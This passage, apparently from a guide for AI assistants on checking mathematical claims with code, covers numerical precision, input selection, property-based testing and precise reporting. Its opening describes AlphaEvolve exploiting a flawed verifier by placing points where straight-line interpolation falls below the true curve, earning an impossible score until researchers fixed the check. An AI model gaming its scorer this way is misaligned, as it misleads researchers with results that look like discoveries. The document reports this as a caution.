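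Another problem was to find the fewest triangles a large network can have when a given share of all possible connections is present. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, and each gave one point on a graph of triangles against connections. The verifier joined the points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. But the curve of true minimums bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two valid points can run below the curve, where no network can exist. AlphaEvolve placed its points to take advantage of this.

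The researchers noticed because mathematicians knew the true curve, and AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the area under that curve. If the problem had been open, the researchers could have mistaken the score for a discovery.

They repaired the verifier with two facts about the true curve: it never falls, and its slope is never more than 3. From each point they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right. The true curve can't rise above any of these lines, so the area below all of them is at least the true area. With this area as the score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

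The other verifiers varied in how much they could prove:

| Problem | How the verifier handled it | What remained uncertain or was lost |
|---|---|---|
| How often can a set of points lie on a set of lines? | Allowed only points with integer coordinates and lines with rational slopes, so it could decide each case exactly | Some arrangements don't fit on an integer grid |
| Beyond what point does a certain function stay non-negative? | Used a fast floating-point version and a slower, more reliable one with fractions | Speed |
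| How many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping? | Accepted a total overlap below about 10⁻²⁰, after which the researchers proved that an exact arrangement exists | The proof is a separate step |
| Which sets of points on a sphere have the same average as the whole sphere, for all polynomials up to a given degree? | Accepted an error below 10⁻⁸ | The sets are only candidates, and proof is left to future work |
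| How large or small can certain polynomials be on a circle? | Sampled points on the circle, then checked the results with more points | The extreme value could lie between two samples |

A proven bound is often weaker than an estimate. In one problem, researchers wanted to find the largest solid that can move through a corridor with two turns in different planes. To get a guaranteed volume, they divided the solid into small cells, moved it in very small steps and counted only the cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This proved that the largest volume is at least 1.81, while their best estimate was 1.84. Standard geometry software was unsuitable because its errors built up in ways that were hard to control.

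Sometimes a different design removes the need for a tolerance. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026) gives the example of packing equal circles into a square. If a program outputs both the centres and the radius, the verifier needs a tolerance for overlap. In Bérczi's version, the program outputs only the centres, and the verifier computes the largest radius that fits. Bérczi warns that changing the harness "changes the meaning of the experiment". Results from before and after such a change are therefore not directly comparable.

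### Agreement to 41 decimal places

If 16 digits aren't enough, the obvious next step is to use more. This usually exposes a false equation, but not always. According to MathWorld's *Infinite Cosine Product Integral*, Bernard Mares was 17 when he proposed this integral, which runs from x = 0 to infinity:

∫ cos(2x) · cos(x) · cos(x/2) · cos(x/3) · cos(x/4) ⋯ dx

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2006), in *Ten Problems in Experimental Mathematics*, computed it and compared it with π/8:

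| | Value |
|---|---|
| Integral | 0.39269908169872415480783042290993786052464543… |
| π/8 | 0.39269908169872415480783042290993786052464617… |

The numbers differ by about 7.4 × 10⁻⁴³, and their digits first differ in the 42nd decimal place. *A091473*, the OEIS entry for the integral's digits, also notes this. A test that compared the numbers to 40 decimal places would pass, although the claim that they are equal is false.

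The blog post *a curious integral* (2023) argues that such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and there is a reason for it. A simpler family of integrals shows the same behaviour. The integral of sinc(x) = sin(x)/x from 0 to infinity is π/2. It stays π/2 as you multiply the integrand by sinc(x/3), then sinc(x/5), and so on up to sinc(x/13). When you multiply by sinc(x/15) as well, it drops to about 0.499999999992646π.

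The drop happens because 1/3 + 1/5 + … + 1/13 is less than 1, but adding 1/15 takes the sum above 1. The researcher who first found the drop, using a well-known algebra program, and the company that sold the program both concluded that it had a bug. A harness using `math.isclose` would have hidden the drop, because the two values differ by only about 1.5 parts in 10¹¹.

For Mares's integral, the corresponding sum must exceed 2, which takes 56 terms, and the resulting difference is far smaller. This argument proves that the integral isn't π/8.

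Close agreement often points to a true equation. In 1993 Enrico Au-Yeung, an undergraduate, added up 500,000 terms of an infinite series and noticed that the total matched 17π⁴/360 to five or six digits. Jonathan Borwein suspected a coincidence and computed the sum more precisely, but the match held to more than 30 digits. The equation was true and followed from a result that someone else had proved two years earlier. But Bailey and colleagues also describe an equation that held to 20,000 digits, though they knew of no proof.

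The number of digits that count as strong evidence also depends on how many formulas someone tried. A computer searching for whole-number coefficients that combine several constants into a given value can match the first few digits by luck. According to Bailey and colleagues, a formula with n coefficients of about d digits each needs at least n × d digits of data. Five three-digit coefficients therefore need at least 15 digits, which is nearly all the precision of a double.

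### What each kind of arithmetic can prove

| Arithmetic | What it can prove | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Integers and fractions | Whether two rational numbers are equal, or which is larger | Can't represent √2 or π exactly, and the numbers can become enormous |
| Symbolic algebra | That two formulas are equal for every value of their variables | May fail to simplify an expression that equals 0 |
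| Interval arithmetic | That a quantity lies within certain bounds, or that a function is positive on a whole range | Can't generally prove that two numbers are equal, and the bounds may be too wide to be useful |
| Higher precision | Nothing without an error bound, but it can give strong evidence for or against an equation | Slower, and some of the digits it prints may be wrong |

**Integers and fractions** are the best choice when the claim allows them. In Python, `Fraction(1, 10) + Fraction(2, 10) == Fraction(3, 10)` evaluates to `True`. But `Fraction(0.1)` converts the double that Python stores for 0.1, including its rounding error, so the assistant has to write `Fraction(1, 10)` or `Fraction("0.1")`.

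Ordinary NumPy integer arrays are also unsafe for large numbers. Their entries are usually 64 bits long, and a result above about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ wraps around to a wrong value, often without a warning. The twelfth power of 3987 is far above that limit.

Exact fractions can be slow because their numerators and denominators grow. Squaring 1/3 thirty times gives a denominator with more than 500 million digits.

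**Symbolic algebra** works with the formula itself. In SymPy, `expand` multiplies out brackets and collects terms. To decide whether two polynomials with exact coefficients are equal, the assistant should expand their difference and check that it is 0. This suits the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, where many polynomial terms have to cancel exactly. SymPy's `==` is not a substitute because it compares how expressions are written, so `(x + 1)**2 == x**2 + 2*x + 1` returns `False`.

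Equality is harder to decide for formulas with functions such as sine and absolute value. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can decide for every such formula whether it is always 0. Two formulas may be equal even if SymPy's `simplify` doesn't reduce their difference to 0. Test code can refute a claim that they are equal by finding one value of x at which they clearly differ.

**Interval arithmetic** stores a lower and an upper bound for each number and rounds them outwards, so the true value stays between them. It can also evaluate a function over a whole range of x at once. For x between 0.01 and 0.02, x − 0.005 lies between 0.005 and 0.015, so (x − 0.005)² − 10⁻⁶ lies between 0.000024 and 0.000224. This proves that the function is positive on the whole range, not just at its ends.

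The same calculation works for every range of width 0.01 up to 1 except the first. From 0 to 0.01, the bounds are −0.000001 and 0.000024, which leaves the sign undecided. The program can keep halving that range, and after four halvings it reaches the range from 0.004375 to 0.005, where both bounds are negative, which refutes the claim.

The result can depend on how the assistant writes the formula. The same function is x² − 0.01x + 0.000024 when multiplied out. On the range from 0.01 to 0.02, this version gives a lower bound of −0.000076, because the program treats the two x's as if they could have different values. The bounds are correct but no longer prove that the function is positive, so the program has to split the range further.

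Interval arithmetic can prove that two numbers differ if their bounds don't overlap. If the bounds overlap, the numbers may be equal or just very close. As a next step for their points on a sphere, Georgiev and colleagues suggest using the interval library Arb to prove that an exact solution exists near an approximate one.

Higher precision is most useful when the assistant repeats the calculation, for example at 30, 60 and then 120 digits. As the precision rises, the difference between the two sides of an equation should keep shrinking if they are equal and settle at a fixed nonzero value if they aren't. For Mares's integral and π/8, the difference looks like rounding error at 30 digits but settles at 7.4 × 10⁻⁴³ at 60 and 120.

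Higher precision works only if every step uses it. In Python's mpmath library, `mpf(0.1)` starts from a double, so its value differs from one tenth after about the 17th digit. Passing a string, as in `mpf("0.1")`, avoids this.

Cancellation can also require a working precision much higher than the precision of the answer. To get Mares's integral to 120 digits, Bailey and colleagues had to subtract numbers that agreed in well over a thousand digits, so they carried 1,600 digits through that part of the calculation. The computation took only about a minute on a computer from 2004. For another of their problems, the algebra program Maple printed 42 decimal places, but only the first 13 were correct.

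### When ordinary floating point is enough

Doubles are accurate enough for most everyday checks. If a user claims that a formula predicts a measured quantity to within 1%, errors in the 16th digit rarely matter unless cancellation makes them much larger. Doubles are also exact for adding, subtracting and multiplying whole numbers, as long as every result stays below 2⁵³ in size. If the claim is about how a floating-point program behaves, the harness has to use the same arithmetic as that program.

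For other claims, the assistant can compare the margin with the likely error. If the sides of an inequality are 3.2 and 3.1, and the calculation is accurate to ten digits, doubles are precise enough to decide the question for those inputs. If the sides are 3.2 and 3.2000000000000001, they aren't, because both numbers round to the same double.

Floating point can also speed up an exact search. A program looking for whole numbers that satisfy an equation can use doubles to discard candidates that are far off, then test the rest with integer arithmetic. The first step needs a tolerance loose enough that rounding can't make the program discard a real solution.

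## Choosing inputs that could expose a false claim

A harness checks only the inputs it is given, so it can compute every case exactly and still miss a counterexample, as the loop over n² + n + 41 did. Assistants tend to start with small, random or ordinary inputs, which are quick to write and catch crude mistakes. But the user has often tried a few such inputs already, so the claim probably holds for them.

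*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) measured how well tests written by language models covered the boundary values each function was designed to handle. The models did well when the source code showed them what to test, scoring about 93% for true-or-false values. They scored much lower on cases they had to think of themselves: 39% for empty inputs, 35% for missing values and 24% for negative numbers. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) adds that the edge cases a model leaves out may be the ones where the code departs from its specification.

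### How often random inputs miss an error

Suppose a harness draws its inputs at random, and each draw has probability p of exposing the error. Then N independent draws all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ.

If a random input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the error, then 1,000 independent draws will all miss it about 37% of the time, and 5,000 will all miss it about 0.7% of the time.

Usually p is unknown, but a run without failures puts an upper limit on it. Solving (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 draws without a failure, the assistant can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.3%, because a higher p would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time.

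However, p depends on how the harness draws its inputs. Take a sorting function that wrongly drops repeated items, and test it on lists of ten random integers:

| Range of the integers | Share of lists with a repeated item |
|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | About 92% |
| 1 to 1,000,000,000 | About 1 in 22 million |

If the test used 1,000 lists from the wider range, they would almost certainly all pass, even though that range looks more thorough. It would be true that fewer than 0.3% of such lists fail, but that wouldn't help someone who wants to sort exam marks, where repeats are common.

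The 3/N bound also can't prove that a claim holds for every input, since a single rare failure would refute the claim. The bound doesn't help when an attacker chooses the inputs either, because an attacker who knows about a rare failure will trigger it every time.

### Polynomial identities

Random inputs are strong evidence when mathematics guarantees that p is large for every false claim of a certain kind. Polynomial identities have this guarantee. Suppose a user claims that, for all numbers w, x, y and z,

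(w² + x²)(y² + z²) = (wy − xz)² + (wz + xy)².

If the claim is false, subtracting one side from the other leaves a polynomial that is not identically zero. Let d be its total degree (the largest sum of exponents in any term), and let S be a finite set of numbers. If the harness picks each variable independently and uniformly from S, then by the *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* the polynomial equals 0 with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of elements in S.

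With one variable, this holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. For more variables, the proof removes one variable at a time:

1. Write the polynomial in powers of the first variable, and let i be the highest power. Its coefficient is a nonzero polynomial in the other variables, with degree at most d − i.
2. By the same argument with fewer variables, that coefficient equals 0 with probability at most (d − i)/|S|.
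3. If the coefficient isn't 0, what remains is a polynomial of degree i in one variable, which equals 0 with probability at most i/|S|.
4. The two probabilities add up to d/|S|.

The identity above has degree 4, so this harness needs very few draws:

```python
import random

for _ in range(3):
    w, x, y, z = [random.randrange(10**6) for _ in range(4)]
    assert (w*w + x*x)*(y*y + z*z) == (w*y - x*z)**2 + (w*z + x*y)**2
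```

If the identity were false, each draw would miss the error with probability at most 4 in a million, and all three would miss it with probability at most 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. This is true of any false identity of degree 4, even one designed to fool the test, as long as the harness draws its numbers after the user states the identity.

A false identity can pass the test if S is too small. If the user had written wz − xy in the last bracket, the two sides would differ by 4wxyz, which is 0 whenever any of the variables is 0. A harness that draws each variable at random from only 0 and 1 would therefore pass this false identity 15 times in 16.

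The lemma also assumes exact arithmetic. The numbers in this test can have 25 digits, too many for doubles, but Python's integers handle them exactly.

The lemma gives no guarantee for other kinds of formula. For example, |x| = x is false for negative numbers, but a test that draws only positive numbers will always pass, however many it draws.

To check a polynomial identity in one variable, the assistant doesn't need random inputs. Two polynomials of degree at most d are identical if they agree at d + 1 different inputs, so d + 1 exact checks prove the identity.

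### Small cases that mislead

Most claims about whole numbers come with no such guarantee. Pólya conjectured in 1919 that for every x from 2 on, at least half of the numbers from 1 to x have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). This is true for every x up to 906,150,256 and fails at 906,150,257.

Tanaka (1980), in *A Numerical Investigation on Cumulative Sum of the Liouville Function*, checked every x up to a billion. The paper's counts show that the conjecture fails for about 305,400 values of x, all between 906,150,257 and 906,488,079. A random x up to a billion therefore has a probability of about 0.0003 of exposing the error. A harness with 1,000 draws would miss it 74% of the time, and one with 10,000 draws 5% of the time. If the harness draws x only from 2 to 100 million, it can't expose the error, however many draws it makes.

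A fast program can now check a billion cases in minutes, but the smallest counterexample to Pólya's conjecture could have been much larger. C. Brian Haselgrove, who disproved the conjecture in 1958, estimated that his counterexample was around 1.8 × 10³⁶¹, which no loop that tries every number will ever reach.

Small numbers fit many patterns by coincidence because there are so few of them, which the mathematician Richard Guy jokingly called the "strong law of small numbers." Guy (1988) collected 35 patterns that small cases suggest but that don't hold up. In one, the first seven terms of the sequence 31, 331, 3331 and so on are prime, but the eighth, 333,333,331, is 17 × 19,607,843, as Mahoney notes in slides on Guy's work.

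An assistant could use algebra instead of a search to show that the pattern must break. The nth number is (10ⁿ⁺¹ − 7)/3, and 10¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 31. So 31 divides the first number and every 15th number after it, which means the 16th can't be prime.

### A factoring method tested on easy numbers

A user says that `find_factor` quickly finds a factor of any composite number with about 50 digits. The assistant needs test numbers whose factors it knows, so it multiplies primes together:

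```python
from sympy import randprime

for _ in range(1000):
    p = randprime(2, 10_000)
    q = randprime(10**49, 10**50)
    assert find_factor(p * q) in (p, q)
print("PASS: finds a factor of any 50-digit number")
```

Each of the 1,000 test numbers has a prime factor below 10,000, although their 50 to 54 digits make them look hard to factor. There are only 1,229 primes below 10,000, so a function that tries them one by one would pass almost instantly. The harness therefore tests only whether `find_factor` finds a factor of these 1,000 numbers. It doesn't time anything, so it can't support the claim that `find_factor` works quickly.

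About 92% of large random integers have a prime factor below 1,000, so random 50-digit numbers are a weaker test than their size suggests. A better harness multiplies two 25-digit primes, each drawn with `randprime(10**24, 10**25)`. A computer that tested a billion primes per second would need more than half a million years to find either one by trying every smaller prime.

But two long primes can still make an easy number:

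| How the assistant chooses the primes | Method that factors the product quickly |
|---|---|
| One is small | Try the small primes in turn |
| They are very close together | Fermat's method, which writes the number as a difference of squares: 10,403 = 102² − 1² = 101 × 103 |
| For one of them, p − 1 has only small prime factors | Pollard's p − 1 method |
| They are random and equally long | None of the above, except by extraordinary luck |

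A user's new method may be equivalent to one of these, so the assistant should test it on each family of inputs separately. If the method succeeds on close primes and fails on random ones, the user learns what it does.

Factoring products of two random 25-digit primes still wouldn't be a breakthrough, because existing programs factor 50-digit numbers easily. The assistant should time the user's method and an existing program on the same numbers, then increase the length. It should also generate fresh primes instead of using published challenge numbers, because the factors of published numbers may be public, and a model that wrote or edited the function may have memorized them.

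### A 3-SAT solver timed on easy formulas

A *3-SAT* formula is a list of clauses about variables that can be true or false. Each clause gives three alternatives, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and at least one must hold. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. A user claims that their solver does this for every formula in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length.

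The assistant generates 1,000 random formulas, each with 200 variables and 400 clauses. It runs the solver on them, which takes a few milliseconds per formula, and reports that the solver is fast.

These formulas are easy because they have so many solutions. There are 2²⁰⁰ ways to choose the values, and a random choice satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so a formula has on average 2²⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁴⁰⁰ solutions, or about 10³⁷. Nearly all formulas with two clauses per variable have a solution, and simple methods find one quickly. A function that returned "satisfiable" without reading the formula would almost always be right, as would one that always returned "unsatisfiable" at 20 clauses per variable.

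Random formulas are hardest near 4.27 clauses per variable, where they change from nearly always satisfiable to nearly always unsatisfiable. For 200 variables, that means about 854 clauses. Ordinary solvers can handle that size too, so the assistant should increase the number of variables at the same ratio and time an ordinary solver alongside the user's.

Random formulas at the hard ratio are still only one family. At least two others are worth adding:

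- **Pigeonhole formulas** encode the impossible task of putting n + 1 pigeons into n holes, one to a hole. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that any solver limited to a common form of reasoning called resolution needs exponentially many steps on them. The assistant can split their long clauses into clauses of three.
- **Factoring formulas** encode the multiplication of two unknown numbers and require the result to be a given product of two random primes. A solver that is fast on every 3-SAT formula has to be fast on these, so it would also be a fast factoring method.

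A factoring formula has very few solutions, unlike the assistant's random formulas, but that doesn't make it easy to solve. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that a polynomial-time algorithm for formulas with at most one solution would give randomized polynomial-time algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The harness also has to check the solver's answers. If the solver returns values for the variables, the harness can substitute them into the formula. An answer of "unsatisfiable" needs other evidence, such as a proof that a separate program can check. Without these checks, a solver could appear fast by giving up early.

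Good timings on all these families wouldn't prove the claim, but bad ones can show that the solver slows down sharply on formulas the first harness left out.

### Checking whether a hardness assumption still holds

An assistant might skip the test and reply that the claim contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. That argument no longer works because, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*, OpenAI's models refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 and a check in Lean confirmed the result. Researchers had used the hypothesis in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems can't have fast algorithms. A model whose training data ends before the refutation may still present the hypothesis as unrefuted, so the assistant should look up the current status of any assumption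 it relies on.

The refutation doesn't make the user's claim true. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the new algorithm takes subexponential time, which is still more than polynomial. For example, 2 to the power √n grows more slowly than any exponential function, such as 1.01ⁿ, but eventually overtakes every polynomial. Root.cz also points out that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper. That bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but Lean hasn't checked the paper's stronger one.

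A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would prove that P equals NP, which few experts expect. In November, an Anthropic model proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that P versus NP itself remains unsolved. The significance of the user's claim is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but it doesn't show where the solver fails.

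Haken's result about pigeonhole formulas doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so those formulas are as useful as before. If the assistant chose a family of inputs only because a paper had used the hypothesis to argue that they were hard, the assistant needs another reason to use them.

### A fault that every test missed

Ordinary software can have the same gap in its inputs. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small web services from written specifications and write its own tests. It built each service five times, and all 15 programs were correct. The researchers then ran the tests on versions of the services with planted faults, 46 in all, to see which the tests caught.

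One service handled payments. If a connection fails, a customer's device may send the same payment request again, so each request carries a key that lets the service recognize a repeat. The specification tied this key to the user. One planted fault tied it to the session instead, which is the period between logging in and logging out. These cases show the difference:

| Second request with the same key | Correct result | Result with the fault |
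|---|---|---|
| Same user, same session | No new payment | No new payment |
| Same user, after logging in again | No new payment | The customer pays twice |
| Different user | New payment | New payment |

Only the middle row exposes the fault, and none of the model's tests covered that row. A similar fault affected the marker the service uses to find the next page of results. The model's tests missed both faults in all five runs, although its own code handled both cases correctly.

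Sion and April also had a second instance of the same model write tests without seeing the first one's conversation, first from the specification alone and then with the code as well. Its tests caught these two faults in 6 of 10 attempts. Across all 46 faults, they caught 95.4% on average, compared with 85.1% for the builder's own tests. A fresh instance with only the specification still caught 90.6%.

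Most of the faults were easy enough that the two sets of tests did equally well, and on one service their results did not differ. The researchers had revised the payment service's specification after a pilot, so they designed these cases knowing what earlier tests had missed. But on the two services written by other companies' models, the independent tests did better on seven faults, and the builder's tests did better on none.

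GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, caught 85.1%, no more than the builder. This result covers only one pair of models, so a different model might still help in other pairings. But it suggests that an assistant can get useful extra test cases just by giving the written statement to a new instance of itself.

### Finding better inputs

The assistant can start with boundary values. For a list, these include an empty list, a single item, repeated items, and items already in order or in reverse. For a number, they include 0, 1, −1 and the values on either side of any limit in the claim. The assistant can find more by reading the code under test, because every `if` divides the inputs into two groups and the harness should test inputs from both.

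*The Imitation Game* (2026) uses a model to generate test inputs for programming problems. The model analyses a correct solution, finds the points where it branches, and writes three sets of inputs: small hand-written cases, cases meant to trigger special behaviour, and guided random cases. The aim is to expose logical mistakes with small inputs, which are also easier for a user to check by hand.

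The assistant should next try structured families, such as the close primes and the pigeonhole formulas, and known hard cases from the literature. Hard cases for a new primality test include Carmichael numbers such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17). These are composite but pass a test based on Fermat's little theorem for every base that shares no factor with them.

Building such inputs can be difficult. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) found that many methods for generating tests with language models ran out of memory or time trying to build huge inputs. Some problems needed inputs with such a strict structure that the methods produced no usable tests. If the assistant can't build a family of inputs it planned to test, it should say so, because testing random inputs instead changes which statement is tested.

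#### Property-based testing

In *property-based testing*, the tester writes down a property that should hold for every input, and a library generates inputs to try to break it. For the earlier claim that `my_sort` sorts every list, Python's Hypothesis library can do this:

```python
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given, settings, strategies as st

@settings(max_examples=2000)
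@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_my_sort(xs):
    out = my_sort(list(xs))
    assert Counter(out) == Counter(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(out, out[1:]))

test_my_sort()
```

When an input makes a test fail, Hypothesis tries simpler versions of it and reports the simplest failure it can find. For a function that drops repeated items, it would report a list like `[0, 0]`, which is much easier to understand than a failing list of 40 random numbers.

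The tester doesn't need to know the right answer for each input. To check a factor f of n, the harness only needs to confirm that f lies strictly between 1 and n and divides n. Sometimes it can instead compare the solver's answers to two related inputs. Renaming the variables in a 3-SAT formula can't change whether it has a solution, so a solver that gives different answers before and after the renaming is wrong at least once.

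The library still has to generate an input that exposes the false claim. By default it mostly produces short lists, so it would be unlikely to find a slow case that needs 1,000 items in order. The assistant can add long, ordered lists with a custom generator or write the case by hand.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Shimari (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, compared property-based tests with hand-picked examples on 16 programming problems whose standard solutions had failed more extensive tests. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds of test. The property-based tests were good at finding performance problems and exploring a wide range of inputs, and the hand-picked examples at catching specific boundary conditions and special patterns. Tanaka et al. recommend using both.

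#### Searching for a counterexample

Finally, the assistant can search for inputs that bring the claim closer to failing. Consider again the claim that a quicksort which splits the list around its first element never needs more than 20,000 comparisons for 1,000 items. Trying every order of 1,000 items is impossible, but seven items have only 5,040 orders:

```python
from itertools import permutations

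worst = max(permutations(range(7)), key=comparisons)
print(worst)          # (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6)
```

Here `comparisons` runs the quicksort and counts its comparisons. The average is about 13.5, and the sorted list reaches the maximum of 21. The assistant can then try a sorted list of 1,000 items, which refutes the claim.

The small search works because bad orders are far more common in short lists than in long ones. If the quicksort keeps the remaining items in their original order when it splits them, 64 of the 5,040 orders of seven items reach the maximum, or about 1.3%. For 1,000 items, about 1 in 10²²⁶⁷ do. Checking every small case can therefore find a weakness that random large cases would practically never reveal.

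If there are too many small cases to test them all, the assistant can start with a random input, change it slightly, and keep the change if it increases the number of comparisons. For an inequality, it can keep changes that bring the two sides closer together. AlphaEvolve found the unwanted gaps in its verifiers through a similar search.

Mathematics can also make a search much faster. Lehman's *On Liouville's Function* (1960) gives formulas for testing Pólya's conjecture at a chosen x without checking every smaller number. With tables of some smaller values, the work grows in proportion to x^(2/3), which is just under a million when x is 906 million. Lehman found a counterexample at 906,180,359, twenty years before Tanaka checked every number up to a billion and found the smallest one.

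## Reporting the exact statement that was tested

Someone who had checked Pólya's conjecture up to a million before Haselgrove disproved it in 1958 could have reported "Pólya's conjecture verified" or "Pólya's conjecture holds for every x from 2 to 1,000,000". The first report would have been wrong, but the second is still true and would have let a later researcher start at 1,000,001 instead of repeating the work.

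When an assistant writes only "verified" after a passing run, the user will naturally assume it verified their claim. The limit of a million is in the code, which many users never open or can't read. They may then repeat the verdict to people who haven't seen the conversation. A correct verdict can also be stated too broadly, as in some of the cases in Gao's study of passing checks.

### What to include

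Suppose a user claims that (1 + 1/x)ˣ is less than e, which is about 2.718, for every x > 0. The assistant tests the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. Its report should cover six things:

| Part of the report | For this run |
|---|---|
| Tested statement | (1 + 1/x)ˣ < e for each whole number x from 1 to 1,000 |
| Cases covered | All 1,000, with none skipped |
| Arithmetic | Double precision; the smallest gap was about 0.00136, far larger than the rounding error |
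| Outcome | The inequality held every time |
| Difference from the claim | The claim covers every positive number, including fractions |
| Still untested | Fractions, and everything above 1,000 |

In a chat, the assistant can report this in three sentences: "(1 + 1/x)ˣ is less than e for each whole number x from 1 to 1,000. I used ordinary floating point, and the smallest gap was 0.00136, which is too large to be a rounding error. I didn't test fractions or larger numbers, so this doesn't prove your claim."

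Here the tested statement differs from the claim only in its range. If the assistant also corrected a formula or chose one meaning of an ambiguous term, it has to mention that too, or the user won't know that it repaired the claim before testing it. If it used random inputs, it should explain how it drew them.

### Wording for four results

| Claim and result | Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
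| **Partial pass:** every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes | "The conjecture passed all tests." | "Every even number from 4 to 1,000,000 is a sum of two primes. This doesn't prove the conjecture, which also covers all larger even numbers." |
| **Full settlement:** (w² + x²)(y² + z²) = (wy − xz)² + (wz + xy)² for all numbers | "The identity held in every test I ran." | "The identity is true for all numbers. SymPy expanded the difference between the two sides and got exactly 0, which proves it." |
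| **Refutation:** if n > 1 and n divides 2ⁿ − 2, then n is prime | "The test failed." | "The claim is false. 341 divides 2³⁴¹ − 2, but 341 = 11 × 31." |
| **Inconclusive run:** (x − 0.005)² − 10⁻⁶ is positive for every x from 0 to 1 | "No counterexamples found." | "The function is positive for every x from 0.01 to 1. Between 0 and 0.01, my bounds allow both positive and negative values, so I can't tell yet whether your claim is true." |

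The poor wording for the identity is too weak, so a user may keep looking for more tests even though the identity is already proved. If an assistant hedges a proof as much as a run of cases that happened to pass, the user can't tell them apart. "No counterexamples found" is accurate, but most people would take it to mean that the claim passed.

If a claim is settled by a formal proof, the report should also confirm that the machine checked the right theorem. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes, in about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed in a statement the next day that all 175,187 files compiled, the proved statement matched the original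 hypothesis, and the proof used no extra unproven assumptions. According to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard called Lean robust while others were still checking the code, but warned that people have to make sure it is proving what they want it to prove.

### Reporting a failure

Suppose the assistant now tries (1 + 1/x)ˣ at x = 10¹⁵. Python returns about 3.035, which is greater than e, so the test fails. But the user's claim is true. The computer can't store 1 + 10⁻¹⁵ exactly, so it rounds it to about 1 + 1.11 × 10⁻¹⁵, and raising that to the power 10¹⁵ magnifies the error. The test refutes only a statement about double-precision arithmetic. An accurate report would be: "At x = 10¹⁵ my program gives 3.035, but this comes from rounding and isn't a counterexample."

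A failed test may also refute only the assistant's paraphrase of the claim. If the assistant drops the condition that p doesn't divide a from Fermat's little theorem, the test fails at p = a = 3, a case the theorem excludes. Before calling a claim false, the assistant should substitute the failing input into the user's original statement and check that it meets every condition.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture*, takes this precaution. Goldbach's conjecture is the claim about even numbers in the first row of the table above. For each even number, the program looks for two primes that add up to it, at least one of which is at most 10⁸. If it found no such pair, it would report a failure, even though a pair of larger primes might exist. Llorente-Saguer therefore says that such a failure would need an exhaustive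 check before it could be treated as a counterexample. In practice the limit is generous, since every even number from 4 to 10¹³ is the sum of two primes, the smaller of which is at most 3,917.

### How mathematicians report a finite check

Goldbach's conjecture is still unproved (Llorente-Saguer, 19 September 2026; the blog Explaining Science, 2019, marked as updated in November 2026). The highest peer-reviewed bound up to which it has been checked is 4 × 10¹⁸. *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps* (Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi, 2014) gives that bound in its full title and in the first sentence of its abstract.

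The project's web page, *Goldbach conjecture verification*, is more detailed. It reports that the team tested every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, which took about 782 years of single-core computing time, but double-checked the results only up to 4 × 10¹⁷, a tenth of the range.

Other papers on related conjectures are just as exact. The full title of *Empirical verification of a new generalisation of Goldbach's conjecture up to 10^12* (2023) also states that the test covers coefficients up to 40. *An intermediate conjecture between Goldbach and Dubner* (2026) credits Oliveira e Silva in its acknowledgments with independently verifying a related statement up to 10¹³, using a program that shared no code with the original.

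An exact bound also lets other people build on the result. *Numerical Verification of the Ternary Goldbach Conjecture up to 8.875e30* (2013) uses the bound of 4 × 10¹⁸ to check a different statement, that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes. It finds a ladder of primes up to about 8.875 × 10³⁰, with gaps small enough for the earlier result to cover. For any odd number in that range, you can then subtract a prime on the ladder and leave an even number no larger than 4 × 10¹⁸. That even number is a sum of two primes, so the odd number is a sum of three. This argument would be impossible if the earlier team had only written "verified for very large numbers".

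Exact reporting also makes corrections easier. After finding two faults in how parallel parts of the program shared data, Llorente-Saguer withdrew the results for four graphics processors, repeated the affected timings and rechecked the range up to 10¹³. The paper ties each result to a version of the program, so readers can tell which ones changed.

Some papers overstate the range they tested. In the abstract of *Empirical Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture Beyond Four Quintillion*, Gosar, Das and Pardasani (2025) say that they tested even integers between four and six quintillion and that the conjecture "holds for this range". That range contains 10¹⁸ even numbers, and the paper lists sums for 32 of them. They add that they lacked the computing resources for an exhaustive test. The results section is more precise and mentions only numbers slightly above 4 × 10¹⁸ and the first even numbers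 around 5 × 10¹⁸.
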